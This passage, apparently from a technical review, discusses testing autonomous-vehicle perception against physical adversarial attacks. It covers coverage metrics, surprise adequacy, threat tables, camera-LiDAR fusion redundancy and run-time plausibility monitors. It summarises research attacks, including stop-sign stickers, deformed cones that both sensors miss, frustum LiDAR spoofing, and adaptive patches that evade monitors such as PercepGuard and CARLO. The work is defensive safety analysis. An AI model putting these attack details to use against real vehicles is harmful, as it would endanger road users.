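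Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. They took two standard attacks and added a term that rewards activating a layer's neurons evenly, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the term's weight, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, two of which predicted steering angles. They correlated each suite's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network.

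Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 possible correlations. Only two were strong and positive, both for the same digit-recognition network, and 33 were negative. No correlation for the steering networks was higher than 0.30. The average attack success rate fell from 65 percent without the extra term to 35 percent at its highest weight.

Raising coverage also distorted the tests. When the researchers raised coverage by about 40 percent in one suite with equal numbers of each handwritten digit, the network labelled 45 percent of the images as "8". They also found that DeepXplore had turned many driving scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer.

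Part of the fall in attack success was to be expected, since an attack that must also raise coverage will usually be less good at fooling the model. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against generating tests to raise coverage, but weaker evidence against using coverage to choose among existing tests. Retraining on coverage-driven tests has not looked promising either. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier team found that the quality of retrained networks did not rise with coverage.

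A more basic problem for attacks is that tests with high neuron coverage may share the training images' biases, as *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out. High coverage implies that the tests exercised many features the network learned in training. But if the training images contained no reflective film, the network may have no neuron that responds to it, and coverage can reach 100 percent without any test of film.

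Newer metrics also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage figure should never fall when testers add a test, should not depend on the order of the tests and should have a known maximum. They examined a 2023 metric based on the variance of neuron outputs. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the original tests. The metric's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4 percent.

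Kim and colleagues also distinguish coverage from the ability to find faults. A test suite containing only difficult cases may find many faults and still have low coverage because it leaves out ordinary cases.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compares each test with the training data. The comparison uses the image's *activation trace*, the list of neuron outputs it produces, usually in one chosen layer. A trace far from those of the training images counts as surprising. *MetaSel* (2025) describes three versions:

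- **Likelihood-based surprise** estimates how probable the trace is, given the training traces. The less probable it is, the higher the surprise.
- **Distance-based surprise** is for classifiers. It takes the distance to the nearest training trace with the same label and divides it by the distance from there to the nearest trace with a different label. Images near the border between two labels therefore score highly.
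- **Mahalanobis surprise** measures the distance to the training traces in a way that allows for how widely they spread in each direction.

Surprise has no upper limit, so to measure coverage, the developer chooses a range and divides it into intervals. If the test images fall into 15 of 20 intervals, *surprise coverage* is 75 percent. Kim wanted tests to be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising", since an image of pure noise would be very surprising but would reveal little about stop signs.

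The most extensive recent comparison is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They used 15 methods to pick small sets of 50 to 200 inputs from large test sets, in 30 settings that included images, text and Android apps. In two of the settings, half the images were adversarial. The table gives the average number of errors among the selected images, of which there were 125 on average:

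| Selection method | Digit recognition | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61 | 56 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 | 122 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 63 | 54 |
| Distance-based surprise | 125 | not applicable |

Neuron coverage did far worse than random selection on digits and far better on steering, so a developer cannot assume that it will help with stop signs. Distance-based surprise was more consistent, finding the most errors in 21 of the 22 classification settings. It found 105 errors on average, compared with about 16 for random selection.

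Many of those errors may have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors and treated each group as one fault. On the adversarial digits, distance-based surprise found twice as many errors as random selection, but they fell into about 7 groups, compared with about 11 for random selection. Distance-based surprise was also the worst method for estimating a network's accuracy, because it is designed to pick inputs that the network gets wrong. Its estimates were off by an average of 73 percentage points, compared with 2 for random selection.

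The digit network was tiny, with about 90,000 parameters, and the attacks on images were all digital, with none printed. Still, distance-based surprise could help testers decide, with little effort, which of several thousand photographed prints to take to the track. They would then need repeated drives to find out how often each one works.

### Driving conditions and their combinations

An attack may depend on the light, the speed or what stands behind the sign, so testers also need to keep track of the conditions they have tried. Suppose they consider five factors with four levels each:

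- **Light:** midday, low sun, dusk, darkness
- **Approach speed:** 20, 30, 40 or 50 km/h
- **Position of the sign:** (1) right kerb, (2) left kerb, (3) central island, (4) set back from the road
- **Background:** (1) sky, (2) trees, (3) buildings, (4) advertising
- **State of the sign:** (1) new, (2) faded, (3) dirty, (4) bent

These give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Getting 299 clean runs for each would take about 306,000 runs, or almost three years of nonstop driving at five minutes per run.

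*Combinatorial testing* covers every pair of levels instead of every complete combination. There are ten pairs of factors with 16 pairs of levels each, or 160 in total. A single test covers ten of them, so the testers need at least 16 tests. The following plan achieves this minimum. Each cell is one test, and its three digits give the position, background and state of the sign:

| Light | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 50 km/h |
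|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| Low sun | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| Dusk | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| Darkness | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

Every pair occurs exactly once. For example, a faded sign in front of trees occurs only at midday and 30 km/h.

Pairwise coverage is 100 percent, but most combinations of three levels are untested. There are ten ways to choose three factors and 64 combinations of levels for each, or 640 triples. Each test covers ten triples, so the 16 tests in this plan cover at most 160, or 25 percent. The only test in darkness at 50 km/h uses a faded sign, so the testers will not notice if a print works only in darkness, at 50 km/h and on a dirty sign.

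A plan with 64 tests can cover every combination of settings for any three of the five factors. That would be a good plan if failures depended on no more than three factors, but an attacker can wait for a combination of all five in which the printed attack works.

The developer may also have left out a factor that matters. Kim and colleagues describe a method that extracts the factors from the images. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of features, and the metric counts how many combinations of feature values the tests cover. They report that the metric correlates strongly with fault detection. But features learned from ordinary photographs may not represent a sticker that wasn't in any of them.

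### A threat table for the stop-sign claim

A developer can count attacks in much the same way. Suppose the car reads signs with a long-range camera and a wide-angle camera, each with its own recognition network. The developer lists the printed attacks that the stop-sign claim allows and enters the number of clean runs with a print designed against each camera:

| Threat | Long-range camera, daylight | Long-range camera, darkness | Wide-angle camera, daylight | Wide-angle camera, darkness |
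|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sticker | 299 | 299 | 299 | 30 |
| Full-size poster | 299 | 30 | 30 | – |
| Reflective film | 30 | – | – | – |
| Second sign beside the first | 30 | – | 30 | – |

Ten of the 16 cells contain tests, so coverage is about 63 percent. The testers tried reflective film only in daylight, although headlights make it effective. That is probably the most serious gap, but filling a less important cell would raise the percentage just as much.

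The coverage percentage also depends on how many runs a cell needs to count as covered. The stop-sign claim requires 299 runs per cell, and only four cells have that many, so coverage by that standard is 25 percent.

For each empty cell, the developer should either add a test or give a reason for not testing. For example, if bench tests show that the wide-angle camera cannot read any sign in darkness before the braking point, attacks on it in darkness do not matter. UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, mentions testing "with adequate coverage", and a table like this one would at least show an assessor what the developer considers adequate.

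A complete table supports the modest sub-claim that the developer has not overlooked any listed threat under any listed condition. This is useful because a test team can easily spend all its track time on small stickers and not notice that nobody has tested film at night.

### Full coverage and the attacker

Even a full table puts no upper limit on an attacker's success rate, because an attack missing from the catalogue has no row, so the developer sees no empty cell for it. For example, a LiDAR catalogue that listed only laser attacks would have had no row for electromagnetic interference.

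One test per cell also provides little evidence about the worst attack in that cell. Suppose 1 in 200 possible attack designs works in each cell, and the testers try one randomly chosen design in each of the 16 cells. The chance that all 16 tests find no working attack is 0.995¹⁶, or about 92 percent. The developer would then probably report full coverage and no failures, even though an attacker who found the right designs could succeed in every cell.

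Similarly, the Hesai XT32 LiDAR resisted a removal attack until an improved version succeeded a year later. In a threat table, the sensor's cell for removal attacks would have held a reassuring result during that year, and would have counted as covered both before and after the improved attack.

Dividing small stickers into ten sizes and ten positions would turn four cells into 400 smaller ones, but each would still contain an enormous number of possible patterns. A better approach is to test each cell with the most effective print that adaptive testers can find. The result then depends on the testers' skill, which coverage does not measure, and an assessor still has to allow for attacks that nobody has listed.

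## Redundancy analysis for fused sensors

A developer cannot list every attack, but may argue that an unlisted attack on one sensor does little harm if another sensor still detects the object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that this argument assumes nobody attacks all the sensors at once, so the software can always fall back on one that still works. A *redundancy analysis* examines whether this assumption holds for a particular vehicle. It has to cover the sensors, the software that combines their data and everything they share.

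### What happens when sensors disagree

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and written rules determine which result the car uses when they disagree, such as when the LiDAR detects a box on the road and the camera does not. Cao and colleagues note that such rules are easier to debug than a neural network and that engineers can build safety measures into them. An engineer can also read the rules and predict how the car will respond to the box.

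In *feature-level fusion*, a single network combines intermediate features from both sensors and produces one list of objects. No written rule determines whether the network reports an object when the sensors disagree. The result depends on what the network learned from its training data, in which the sensors probably agreed most of the time.

Early fusion combines the sensor data before detection. For example, the software may project each LiDAR point onto the camera image and attach the camera's scores for that spot. If the camera mistakes a box for empty road, the LiDAR points from the box carry scores that suggest empty road, and the detector receives conflicting data. In a related design, the software searches the LiDAR data only where the camera has detected something. If the camera misses the box, the software doesn't search for it there, even if the LiDAR measured it clearly.

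Every design has to trade hidden objects against phantom ones. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 real objects and reports a false object in 1 of 1,000 empty scenes, and all these errors are independent:

| Rule for reporting an object | Real objects missed | False objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| One of two sensors is enough | 1 in a million | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Both sensors must agree | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
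| Two of three sensors must agree | about 3 in a million | about 3 in a million |

If a detection by either of two sensors is enough to stop the car, an attacker must defeat both to hide an object, but a phantom in either one will stop the car. If both sensors must agree, the attacker can hide an object by defeating either one, but a phantom must appear in both. Requiring two of three sensors to agree withstands any attack on a single sensor, but it means adding a third sensor. Learned fusion has the same trade-off in its confidence threshold, because a lower threshold accepts more real objects and more phantoms.

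For *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated LiDAR phantoms with no counterpart in the camera image. Three fusion models generally accepted fewer than 5 percent of them. A fourth, EPNet, accepted far more, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack. A more sophisticated attack by the same team could hide half of all cars at 35 metres from every model in the comparison except EPNet. One model is weak evidence, but a detector that readily accepts objects should be easier to fool with phantoms and harder to hide cars from.

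### The independence calculation

If the camera and the LiDAR each miss an object once in 1,000 cases, they miss it together once in a million, but only if the misses are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera misses)

If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1 in 1,000 objects and their misses are independent, the LiDAR also misses 1 in 1,000 of the objects the camera misses, so both sensors miss 1 in 1,000,000. But the camera may miss mostly small, dark objects, which also return few laser echoes. If the LiDAR misses 1 in 10 of the objects the camera misses, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than under independence.

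Developers are tempted to multiply the sensors' separate miss rates because the joint miss rate is hard to measure directly. Showing that the joint rate is below one in a million, at 95 percent confidence, takes about three million independent encounters without a joint miss. Estimating each separate rate takes only a few thousand encounters, but multiplying them assumes that the sensors' misses are independent.

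A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. Reliability engineers often allow for it with a *beta factor*, the share of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. If two channels each miss 1 in 1,000 cases and the beta factor is 1 percent, shared causes make both miss in 1 of 100,000 cases, ten times the rate expected from independent misses.

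A physical attack can make both sensors miss the same object. Suppose an attack is present in 1 of 100,000 encounters and defeats both sensors half the time. It then adds 0.00001 × 0.5, or 5 joint misses per million encounters, compared with 1 per million from random faults. Making each sensor ten times as reliable against ordinary faults would reduce the random joint misses to 0.01 per million, but the total would only fall from about 6 per million to about 5.

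The 1 in 100,000 attack frequency can't be measured as a constant, because publishing a paper about an attack can make it more frequent, which is not true of fog. The frequency also depends on how many people want to harm the operator, whether earlier attackers were caught and how many vulnerable cars are on the road. Years of driving without an attack therefore provide little evidence about how often a fleet will be attacked in the year after someone puts a working design online.

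A developer can still calculate that, in this example, the attack causes as many joint misses as chance does if it is present in 1 of 500,000 encounters. But no developer can show that an attack will stay rarer than that. The safety case should therefore rest on how often the attack succeeds when it is present, which testers can measure. The stop-sign claim already takes this form because it counts only approaches to signs that an attacker has prepared.

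### A traffic cone that both sensors miss

Stickers change what a camera records but barely affect LiDAR, and aiming a laser at a LiDAR is not an established way to fool a camera's detector. Cao and colleagues wanted a single attack that would affect both sensors, so they altered the shape of objects. Using digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, they searched for small deformations that would make the camera and LiDAR detectors fail together. The deformations moved points on the surface by about 3 centimetres on average, which left the cone looking slightly worn.

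The team inserted the objects into 100 recorded road scenes and tested four combinations of detectors from Apollo and Autoware.AI. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. Attacks with the cone and the bench succeeded in every scene, and attacks with the toy car succeeded in at least 91 percent.

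Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 percent of scenes. A developer who tested fusion with randomly damaged cones would have correctly found that at least one sensor detected such cones 92 percent of the time.

Physical tests covered parts of the attack. In scans from a real car's LiDAR, the detector found a printed cube, 75 centimetres wide, in one of 108 scans and an ordinary cube of the same size in 84 of 99. In a laboratory with a miniature road, the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one of them found an ordinary cone at 19. In simulation, a car controlled by Apollo drove into the deformed cone at 30 km/h in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone every time.

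These results refute the general assumption that an attacker cannot defeat camera and LiDAR together. They are weaker evidence about cars on sale today, because the attackers had full knowledge of the detectors, which dated from around 2020, and nobody drove a complete automated car towards a full-size cone. The experiments also did not test learned fusion. However, toy cars designed to defeat one combination of detectors also worked against other combinations in about 75 percent of cases, although some of those combinations shared a detector.

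### False LiDAR points that agree with the camera

Hallyburton and colleagues attacked only the LiDAR, but designed the attack to be consistent with the camera. A single camera image shows a car's direction but does not measure its distance, so the car could be anywhere in a pyramid that widens outward from the camera. An attacker who places false LiDAR points inside this pyramid, in front of the real car or behind it, creates an object that matches the camera image. The researchers call this a *frustum attack*, after the geometric term for a pyramid with its tip cut off.

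In one example, the real car was 25 metres away and had returned 238 LiDAR points. The attack added 20 points about 7 metres behind it, and the fusion model reported a car at the false position and none at the real one. This model allows only one object per camera detection, so it dropped the real car when it accepted the false one. A random cluster of false points worked about as well as points that formed the outline of a car.

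The team simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven models, four of which used fusion. For cars between 15 and 40 metres away, an attacker could create a phantom in nearly 100 percent of cases. But a car counted as "attackable" if any of a large set of combinations of distance and number of points (up to 200) worked. An attacker at the roadside does not know which combination will work on the next car, so the success rate of a single attempt could be much lower.

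The tracker may also discard a single phantom. The researchers therefore simulated ten injections over two seconds, each closer to the victim's car than the last. The tracker accepted eight and predicted a collision about a second later. In another simulation, five injections made the car ahead appear to pull away, which could cause a car with adaptive cruise control to speed up towards it.

The team has placed and moved the points on real hardware, with the attacker's device and the victim's sensor, a VLP-16, both stationary. Sato and colleagues could not inject a chosen shape into any newer model, so the high simulated rates probably overstate the danger to cars with newer sensors.

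### Attacks through the camera alone

The independence calculation also assumes that an unaffected sensor can override an affected one. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on six models with early or feature-level fusion by altering the camera images and leaving the LiDAR data unchanged.

With a patch on the object itself, the fusion models' average confidence that the object was present fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while a camera-only model's fell from 0.955 to 0.095. The LiDAR data therefore helped, but far less than a separate LiDAR detector should have, since the patch would not have changed that detector's input. When one network processes both sensors, corrupted camera features can spoil the combined result, so the two sensors count as one channel in the redundancy calculation.

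A patch on the road, designed to make nearby objects disappear, worked against two of the six fusion models, both called BEVFusion but built by different teams. Their mean average precision, a measure of overall detection quality, fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four models were practically unaffected. Cheng and colleagues had predicted this by measuring which parts of the image each model was sensitive to. The two vulnerable models were sensitive to the whole scene, and the others mainly to the objects in it. A developer's statement that it uses sensor fusion is therefore useful for judging resilience only if it specifies the kind of fusion, and preferably the model.

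The real-world evidence is limited. Photographs of pedestrians with a patch nearby were inserted into 30 recorded scenes, and the original LiDAR data was kept. Detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. Whether a car would have failed to brake depends on its confidence threshold and its tracker.

### Bird's-eye-view and end-to-end models

Many newer systems combine data from their sensors in a *bird's-eye view*, a map-like representation of the surroundings from above. In *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) attacked several bird's-eye-view models in the CARLA simulator and found "limited resilience" even in those that fuse sensors.

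These models often use earlier measurements too, which gives them redundancy over time. One version of BEVFusion combines the current LiDAR scan with the previous nine, so an object that disturbs only the latest scan may still show up in the older ones. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, designed an object to overcome this redundancy. They placed a digital traffic cone at a fixed position in recorded scenes, recalculated how it would have appeared in the current and earlier measurements, and optimised its colours and, for the fusion models, its shape. They report that this effectively suppressed detection of the cone in BEVFusion, another fusion model and a camera-only model with a memory. A developer should not treat ten scans of the same deformed cone as independent, because the same object affects them all.

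The study used full access to the models and no printed object. It also counted a cone as missed if the model reported it more than a metre from its true position, but a car might well brake for a cone reported slightly out of place.

Fused sensors may also fail together because they rely on shared timing. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a 2025 attack that makes a fusion model combine camera and LiDAR data from different moments. The survey classifies this attack as digital. It would count as physical only if someone outside the car could delay a sensor's data.

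Redundancy is harder to analyse in end-to-end models, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path, because there may be no separate list of objects from each sensor to compare. The developer can still attack one sensor at a time and measure how far the planned path changes, but having two kinds of sensor is not enough to claim two independent channels.

### How much harder fusion makes an attack

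Fusion stops some attacks. The simple LiDAR phantoms mostly failed against three of the four learned fusion models, and the road patch failed against four of six. An attacker who has to fool two sensors by separate means also needs more equipment and better timing.

According to Khan and Hasan (2026) in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, such an attack would require an infrared projector for the camera, a second device for the LiDAR and a good estimate of how the two sensors are aligned on the victim's car. The two false signals would have to arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other and stay aligned while the car moves. Strong sunlight could wash out the projection. These constraints would justify rating the attack as less feasible than one using a printed patch.

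The same paper reports that phantoms appeared in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5 percent), but this is poor evidence that the attack defeats fusion. The researchers inserted finished images and LiDAR points into recorded data instead of using attack hardware. Their detector was based on PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only model, and the paper reports no comparison run without the false camera image. The result may show little more than that a LiDAR detector recognises realistic LiDAR points.

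A third type of sensor would raise the attacker's costs again. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions, but they warn that an object's shape can affect radar as well. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which specially made objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at once. Extra sensors therefore help more against attackers who need a separate device for each sensor than against a single object that affects them all. Such an object needs no synchronisation and can stay on the road after the attacker has left, but it can be expensive to make. Cao and colleagues would have needed an industrial printer to make their one-metre cone at full size.

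### What an acceptable analysis contains

The developer should start with the final decision to brake, trace it back through every channel that can trigger it, and list everything the channels share. Sensors may share a mounting position, a power supply, a clock or a calibration file. They also observe the same object, which Cao and colleagues exploited. The list should include the fusion software or the tracker if either can discard a correct detection, because every channel passes through it.

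Dependence between the recognition networks is harder to find. Two networks may have learned from the same images, which contain labelling mistakes and lack examples of reflective film. The developer can look for dependence by counting the objects that both networks miss in difficult recordings. If each network misses 100 of 10,000 objects and their errors are independent, both should miss about one of the same objects. If both miss 20, each network misses 20 percent of the objects that the other misses, and the developer has to use that figure instead of 1 percent. A low count would be encouraging for ordinary scenes, but it would not cover scenes designed by an attacker.

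Redundancy analysis needs tests with one sensor under attack, then with several. Each test should include attempts to hide a real object and attempts to make a nonexistent one appear. It should record the output of the fused system and, if the car has separate detectors, the output of each sensor's detector. Switching a sensor off is not an adequate substitute for attacking it, because software that handles missing data well may still accept false data. A run-time check for disagreement between sensors can help only if the sensors disagree under attack. The testers should know the fusion rule so that they can target the sensor that is easiest to fool or look for a single cause that affects them all.

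LiDAR adds little redundancy for the stop-sign claim, because it can detect a plate on a post but is much worse than a camera at reading it. The redundancy comes from the map and from having more than one camera. Suppose a temporary sign is missing from the map, and the car stops if either its long-range or its wide-angle camera recognises the sign. If a print fools each camera on 5 percent of approaches and the failures are independent, both cameras fail on 0.25 percent of approaches, which is within the limit of 1 percent. But if the wide-angle camera fails on 60 percent of the approaches where the long-range camera fails, both fail on 3 percent of approaches and the claim is false.

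The developer can test the complete car without assuming how the two cameras' failures are related. No test track could support a failure limit of one in a million, but 299 approaches without a failure are enough to support a limit of 1 in 100 for the print and conditions tested. The redundancy analysis shows that the test should use a print that the testers have optimised against both cameras at once, placed on a sign that the map does not contain.

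## Plausibility monitors

A *plausibility monitor* is a run-time check that flags perception outputs that violate physical, temporal or cross-sensor expectations. If a sticker on a stop sign fools both cameras, for example, a monitor could still compare their output with the sign's eight-sided shape and with the map, which may show a stop sign at that spot. Because these checks do not depend on what caused the error, they may also detect attacks that no developer has listed.

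A monitor supports the stop-sign claim only if it detects the misread sign early enough and the car then responds safely. Published tests mostly cover detection.

### Laser beams that pass through a car

A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 LiDAR points. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) found that three detectors accepted a fake car made of about 60 points as real in roughly 80 percent of cases. A real car can return that few points if another vehicle blocks most of the laser beams, but nothing stood in front of the fake car, and most beams passed through the space it appeared to occupy.

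Their monitor, CARLO, uses this contradiction:

1. It takes each box that the detector has labelled as a car, together with all LiDAR points in that direction.
2. It calculates the share of those points that lie behind the box. Few beams get past a solid car, so a very low share clears the car and a very high share marks it as fake.
3. If the share is in between, the monitor divides the box into 25-centimetre cells and traces which of them the beams crossed. This takes about 100 milliseconds per car.
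4. If the beams crossed too many cells, the monitor removes the car from the list of objects.

The researchers added false points to recordings from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The monitor reduced the mean attack success rate to 5.5 percent. It detected about 95 percent of the fake cars, and at least 99.5 percent of its alarms were correct.

The 99.5 percent figure depends on how many attacks the test contained. If every scan had one fake car, the monitor may have raised up to 0.005 false alarms per scan, or about 170 an hour at ten scans a second. Each false alarm deletes the detection of a real car. All the real cars the monitor rejected were at least 40 metres away, which Sun and colleagues consider too far to affect immediate driving. That is reasonable in town, but a car travelling at 100 km/h needs more than 40 metres to stop.

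Sun and colleagues also attacked one of the detectors with full knowledge of CARLO. They tried to make the detector draw a smaller box around the fake car, so that the box would contain less empty space. The attack failed because their method moved all the false points together, which hardly changed the size of the box. The failure of one method is weak evidence that CARLO resists others. The frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues can put false points behind a real car, where beams do not normally reach. CARLO would treat most of that space as hidden and would probably accept the fake.

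*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes other physical checks, which look for the shadow a solid object leaves in the LiDAR data or compare the density of the object's points with its distance.

### Objects that move like something else

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller et al., 2023) describes PercepGuard, a monitor that checks whether an object's label fits its movement. The car's detector labels an object and draws a box around it in each camera image, and the tracker links the boxes across images. A small neural network then predicts the label using only the boxes' positions and sizes. If its label differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The check needs about five images.

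The researchers tried to make a detector label cars as people. An attacker who knows about the monitor can design a patch that also makes the detector's bounding box tall and narrow. If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed as the car with the detector, its box hardly moves, like that of a pedestrian in front of a stationary car. Man and colleagues therefore added the detecting car's own speed and its speed relative to the object to the monitor's inputs. A "pedestrian" who stays ten metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h would have to be running at 50 km/h, so the monitor now also checks whether the sensors agree.

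| Attack | Speed data in the monitor | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of the monitor, patch on the car | no | 99.6–100% |
| Aware, small patch | no | 98.7% |
| Aware, large patch | no | 85.7% |
| Aware, projection over most of the scene | no | 42.4% |
| Aware, large patch | yes | 99.4% |
| Aware, projection over most of the scene | yes | 96.9% |
| Aware, large patch and false speed-sensor data | yes | 85.3% |
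| Aware, large patch and false speed-sensor and LiDAR data | yes | 72.7% |

The results without speed data come from real videos and the results with speed data come from a simulator, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the speed data. For the projection in real videos, the paper reports that 62.7 percent of attacks both fooled the detector and escaped the monitor, but its formula gives about 51 percent, and either rate would be unacceptable. False alarms affected 5 percent of tracked objects in the real videos and 8 percent in the simulator. At those rates, a car that tracks 500 objects an hour would have at least 25 false alarms an hour.

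In the road tests, the team either mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a vehicle or projected images onto the vehicle from the car behind. The monitor detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two at about 3 km/h, a normal speed for a pedestrian. The road tests left out the large patch, which had evaded the monitor most often in the digital tests, because it would have needed a screen of about 120 inches.

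PercepGuard would add little support to the stop-sign claim. It can detect a picture of a stop sign on a moving truck, because real stop signs do not move. But stop signs and speed limit signs both stand still and produce similar bounding boxes, and the simulated version put all traffic signs in one category. Man and colleagues cite another approach, more promising for misread signs, that checks a sign's colour, text and shape.

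Checks for sudden changes also have a weakness against printed patterns. In a case from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), the car reads a stop sign correctly in three frames before the attacker changes the label to a speed limit, and a language model detects the inconsistency. A printed pattern is on the sign from the start, so the car may never get those three correct readings.

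An attack can produce consistent false motion. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern that looks different from different angles, so the object's estimated position shifts smoothly as the car approaches. In the reported case, this false motion caused unnecessary braking. According to the paper, consistency checks reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

Several other monitors compare measurements over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where objects should be in the next LiDAR scan. It reports a 98 percent success rate in detecting fake cars, but leaves smaller objects to future work. *ADoPT* compares the raw points instead, because a detector may miss pedestrians and cyclists, and a monitor that relies on bounding boxes cannot then check them. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues,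 2024) defends object tracking and reports that attackers who know about the monitor need perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks objects together with the relationships between them, and also claims resistance to adaptive attacks, after tests on datasets and in real driving.

### Agreement with the map and the surroundings

A map check for the stop-sign claim could be simple. The software looks up the car's position on a map, which a print on the sign cannot change, and finds a stop sign 30 metres ahead. It calculates where the sign should appear in the camera image and checks what the network reports there. If the network reports a different sign or none for several images in a row, the monitor raises an alarm.

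The check cannot help with temporary signs. It also depends on the car's estimated position, which an attacker may be able to shift with false satellite signals. The monitor would then check for the sign in the wrong place.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks the car's reported position against its camera images. The software finds distinctive points in the images, such as corners and edges, and calculates their positions in space. It then uses the car's reported movement to predict where the points should appear in the next image. If the reported position drifts sideways but the surroundings do not, the predicted and actual points no longer match, and the software raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if the reported position jumps while the surroundings change smoothly.

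PhyScout uses the same points to check objects. If a car's label changes to "bird" or its box suddenly disappears, while the points that were inside the box keep moving as before, the object has probably not changed. But a sign that the network never detects has no earlier box, so this check would miss it.

In simulation, PhyScout detected every type of attack the researchers tried in 55 to 75 milliseconds, less than the 208 milliseconds Apollo took to turn false data into a driving command. However, the researchers inserted false messages into the software instead of attacking sensors. In one test, the reported position moved 20 centimetres sideways per frame. An attacker who knew the alarm threshold would probably move it more slowly. In their two adaptive attacks, the researchers tried only to increase the mismatch between predicted and actual points. They did not try to keep it small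 during a position attack.

The only physical test used a small indoor robot, which approached printed stop signs at 1 m/s. The monitor detected all the altered signs and raised no false alarms on the ordinary ones. The paper reports 20 trials in one place and 10 in another. Either way, the test provides almost no evidence of how often the monitor would raise a false alarm in a year of driving.

### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

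At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 camera frames an hour. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of them would raise 36 false alarms an hour, and passengers would not tolerate a car that braked for each one.

The developer could require three consecutive alarms before the car reacts. If the errors are independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The car would then react to a false alarm about once in 28,000 hours, or three years, of nonstop driving. The third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

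Errors in successive frames are rarely independent. Low sun or dirt on the lens affects many frames in a row, and a life-size advertisement showing a pedestrian looks equally odd in each image. Suppose the average rate is still 0.1 percent per frame, but after one false alarm the next frame has a 90 percent chance of another. The 36 alarms an hour then come in 3.6 groups, averaging ten frames each. In 81 percent of the groups there are at least three alarms in a row, so the car reacts about 2.9 times an hour, roughly 80,000 times as often as if the errors were independent.

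Waiting for ten consecutive alarms would reduce the rate to about 1.4 an hour but would delay the response by 0.9 seconds, or 12.5 metres of travel. It would also help an attacker who knows the rule and can avoid raising an alarm in one frame out of ten.

Even rare false alarms can far outnumber attacks. If a fleet encounters one attack in 10,000 hours and the monitor causes 2.9 false reactions an hour, there are 29,000 false reactions for every attack. The developer therefore has to design the car's response mainly for false alarms.

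### Fallbacks and provoked stops

After an alarm, the car might ignore the suspicious sensor, slow down, stop in its lane, pull over or ask the driver, if there is one, to take control. The safest choice depends on the road. Stopping unnecessarily at a junction usually delays the car by a few seconds, but stopping in a motorway lane can cause a rear-end collision.

PhyScout instructs the control software to ignore the false command, but Xu and colleagues did not test what the car should do instead. If a stop sign is hidden, ignoring the command to continue does not make the car brake. Man and colleagues also exclude planning from their work.

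For the stop-sign claim, a sensible fallback is to treat any suspicious sign at a junction as a stop sign, but the alarm must come early enough for the car to stop. Suppose the monitor needs five frames, waits for three consecutive alarms and takes 0.1 seconds to compute the result. At 10 frames a second, the car reacts 0.7 seconds after the first misreading, having travelled almost 10 metres at 50 km/h. If it needs 20 metres to stop, it can stop in time when it first misreads the sign at 40 metres, but not at 25 metres.

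An attacker may also trigger the fallback on purpose. Sun and colleagues warn that a fake car could make a vehicle brake hard and injure its passengers, or keep it waiting at traffic lights and block the road. A monitor that removes the fake car would prevent this. But if the monitor stops the vehicle whenever something looks implausible, the attacker can stop it with even a badly made fake.

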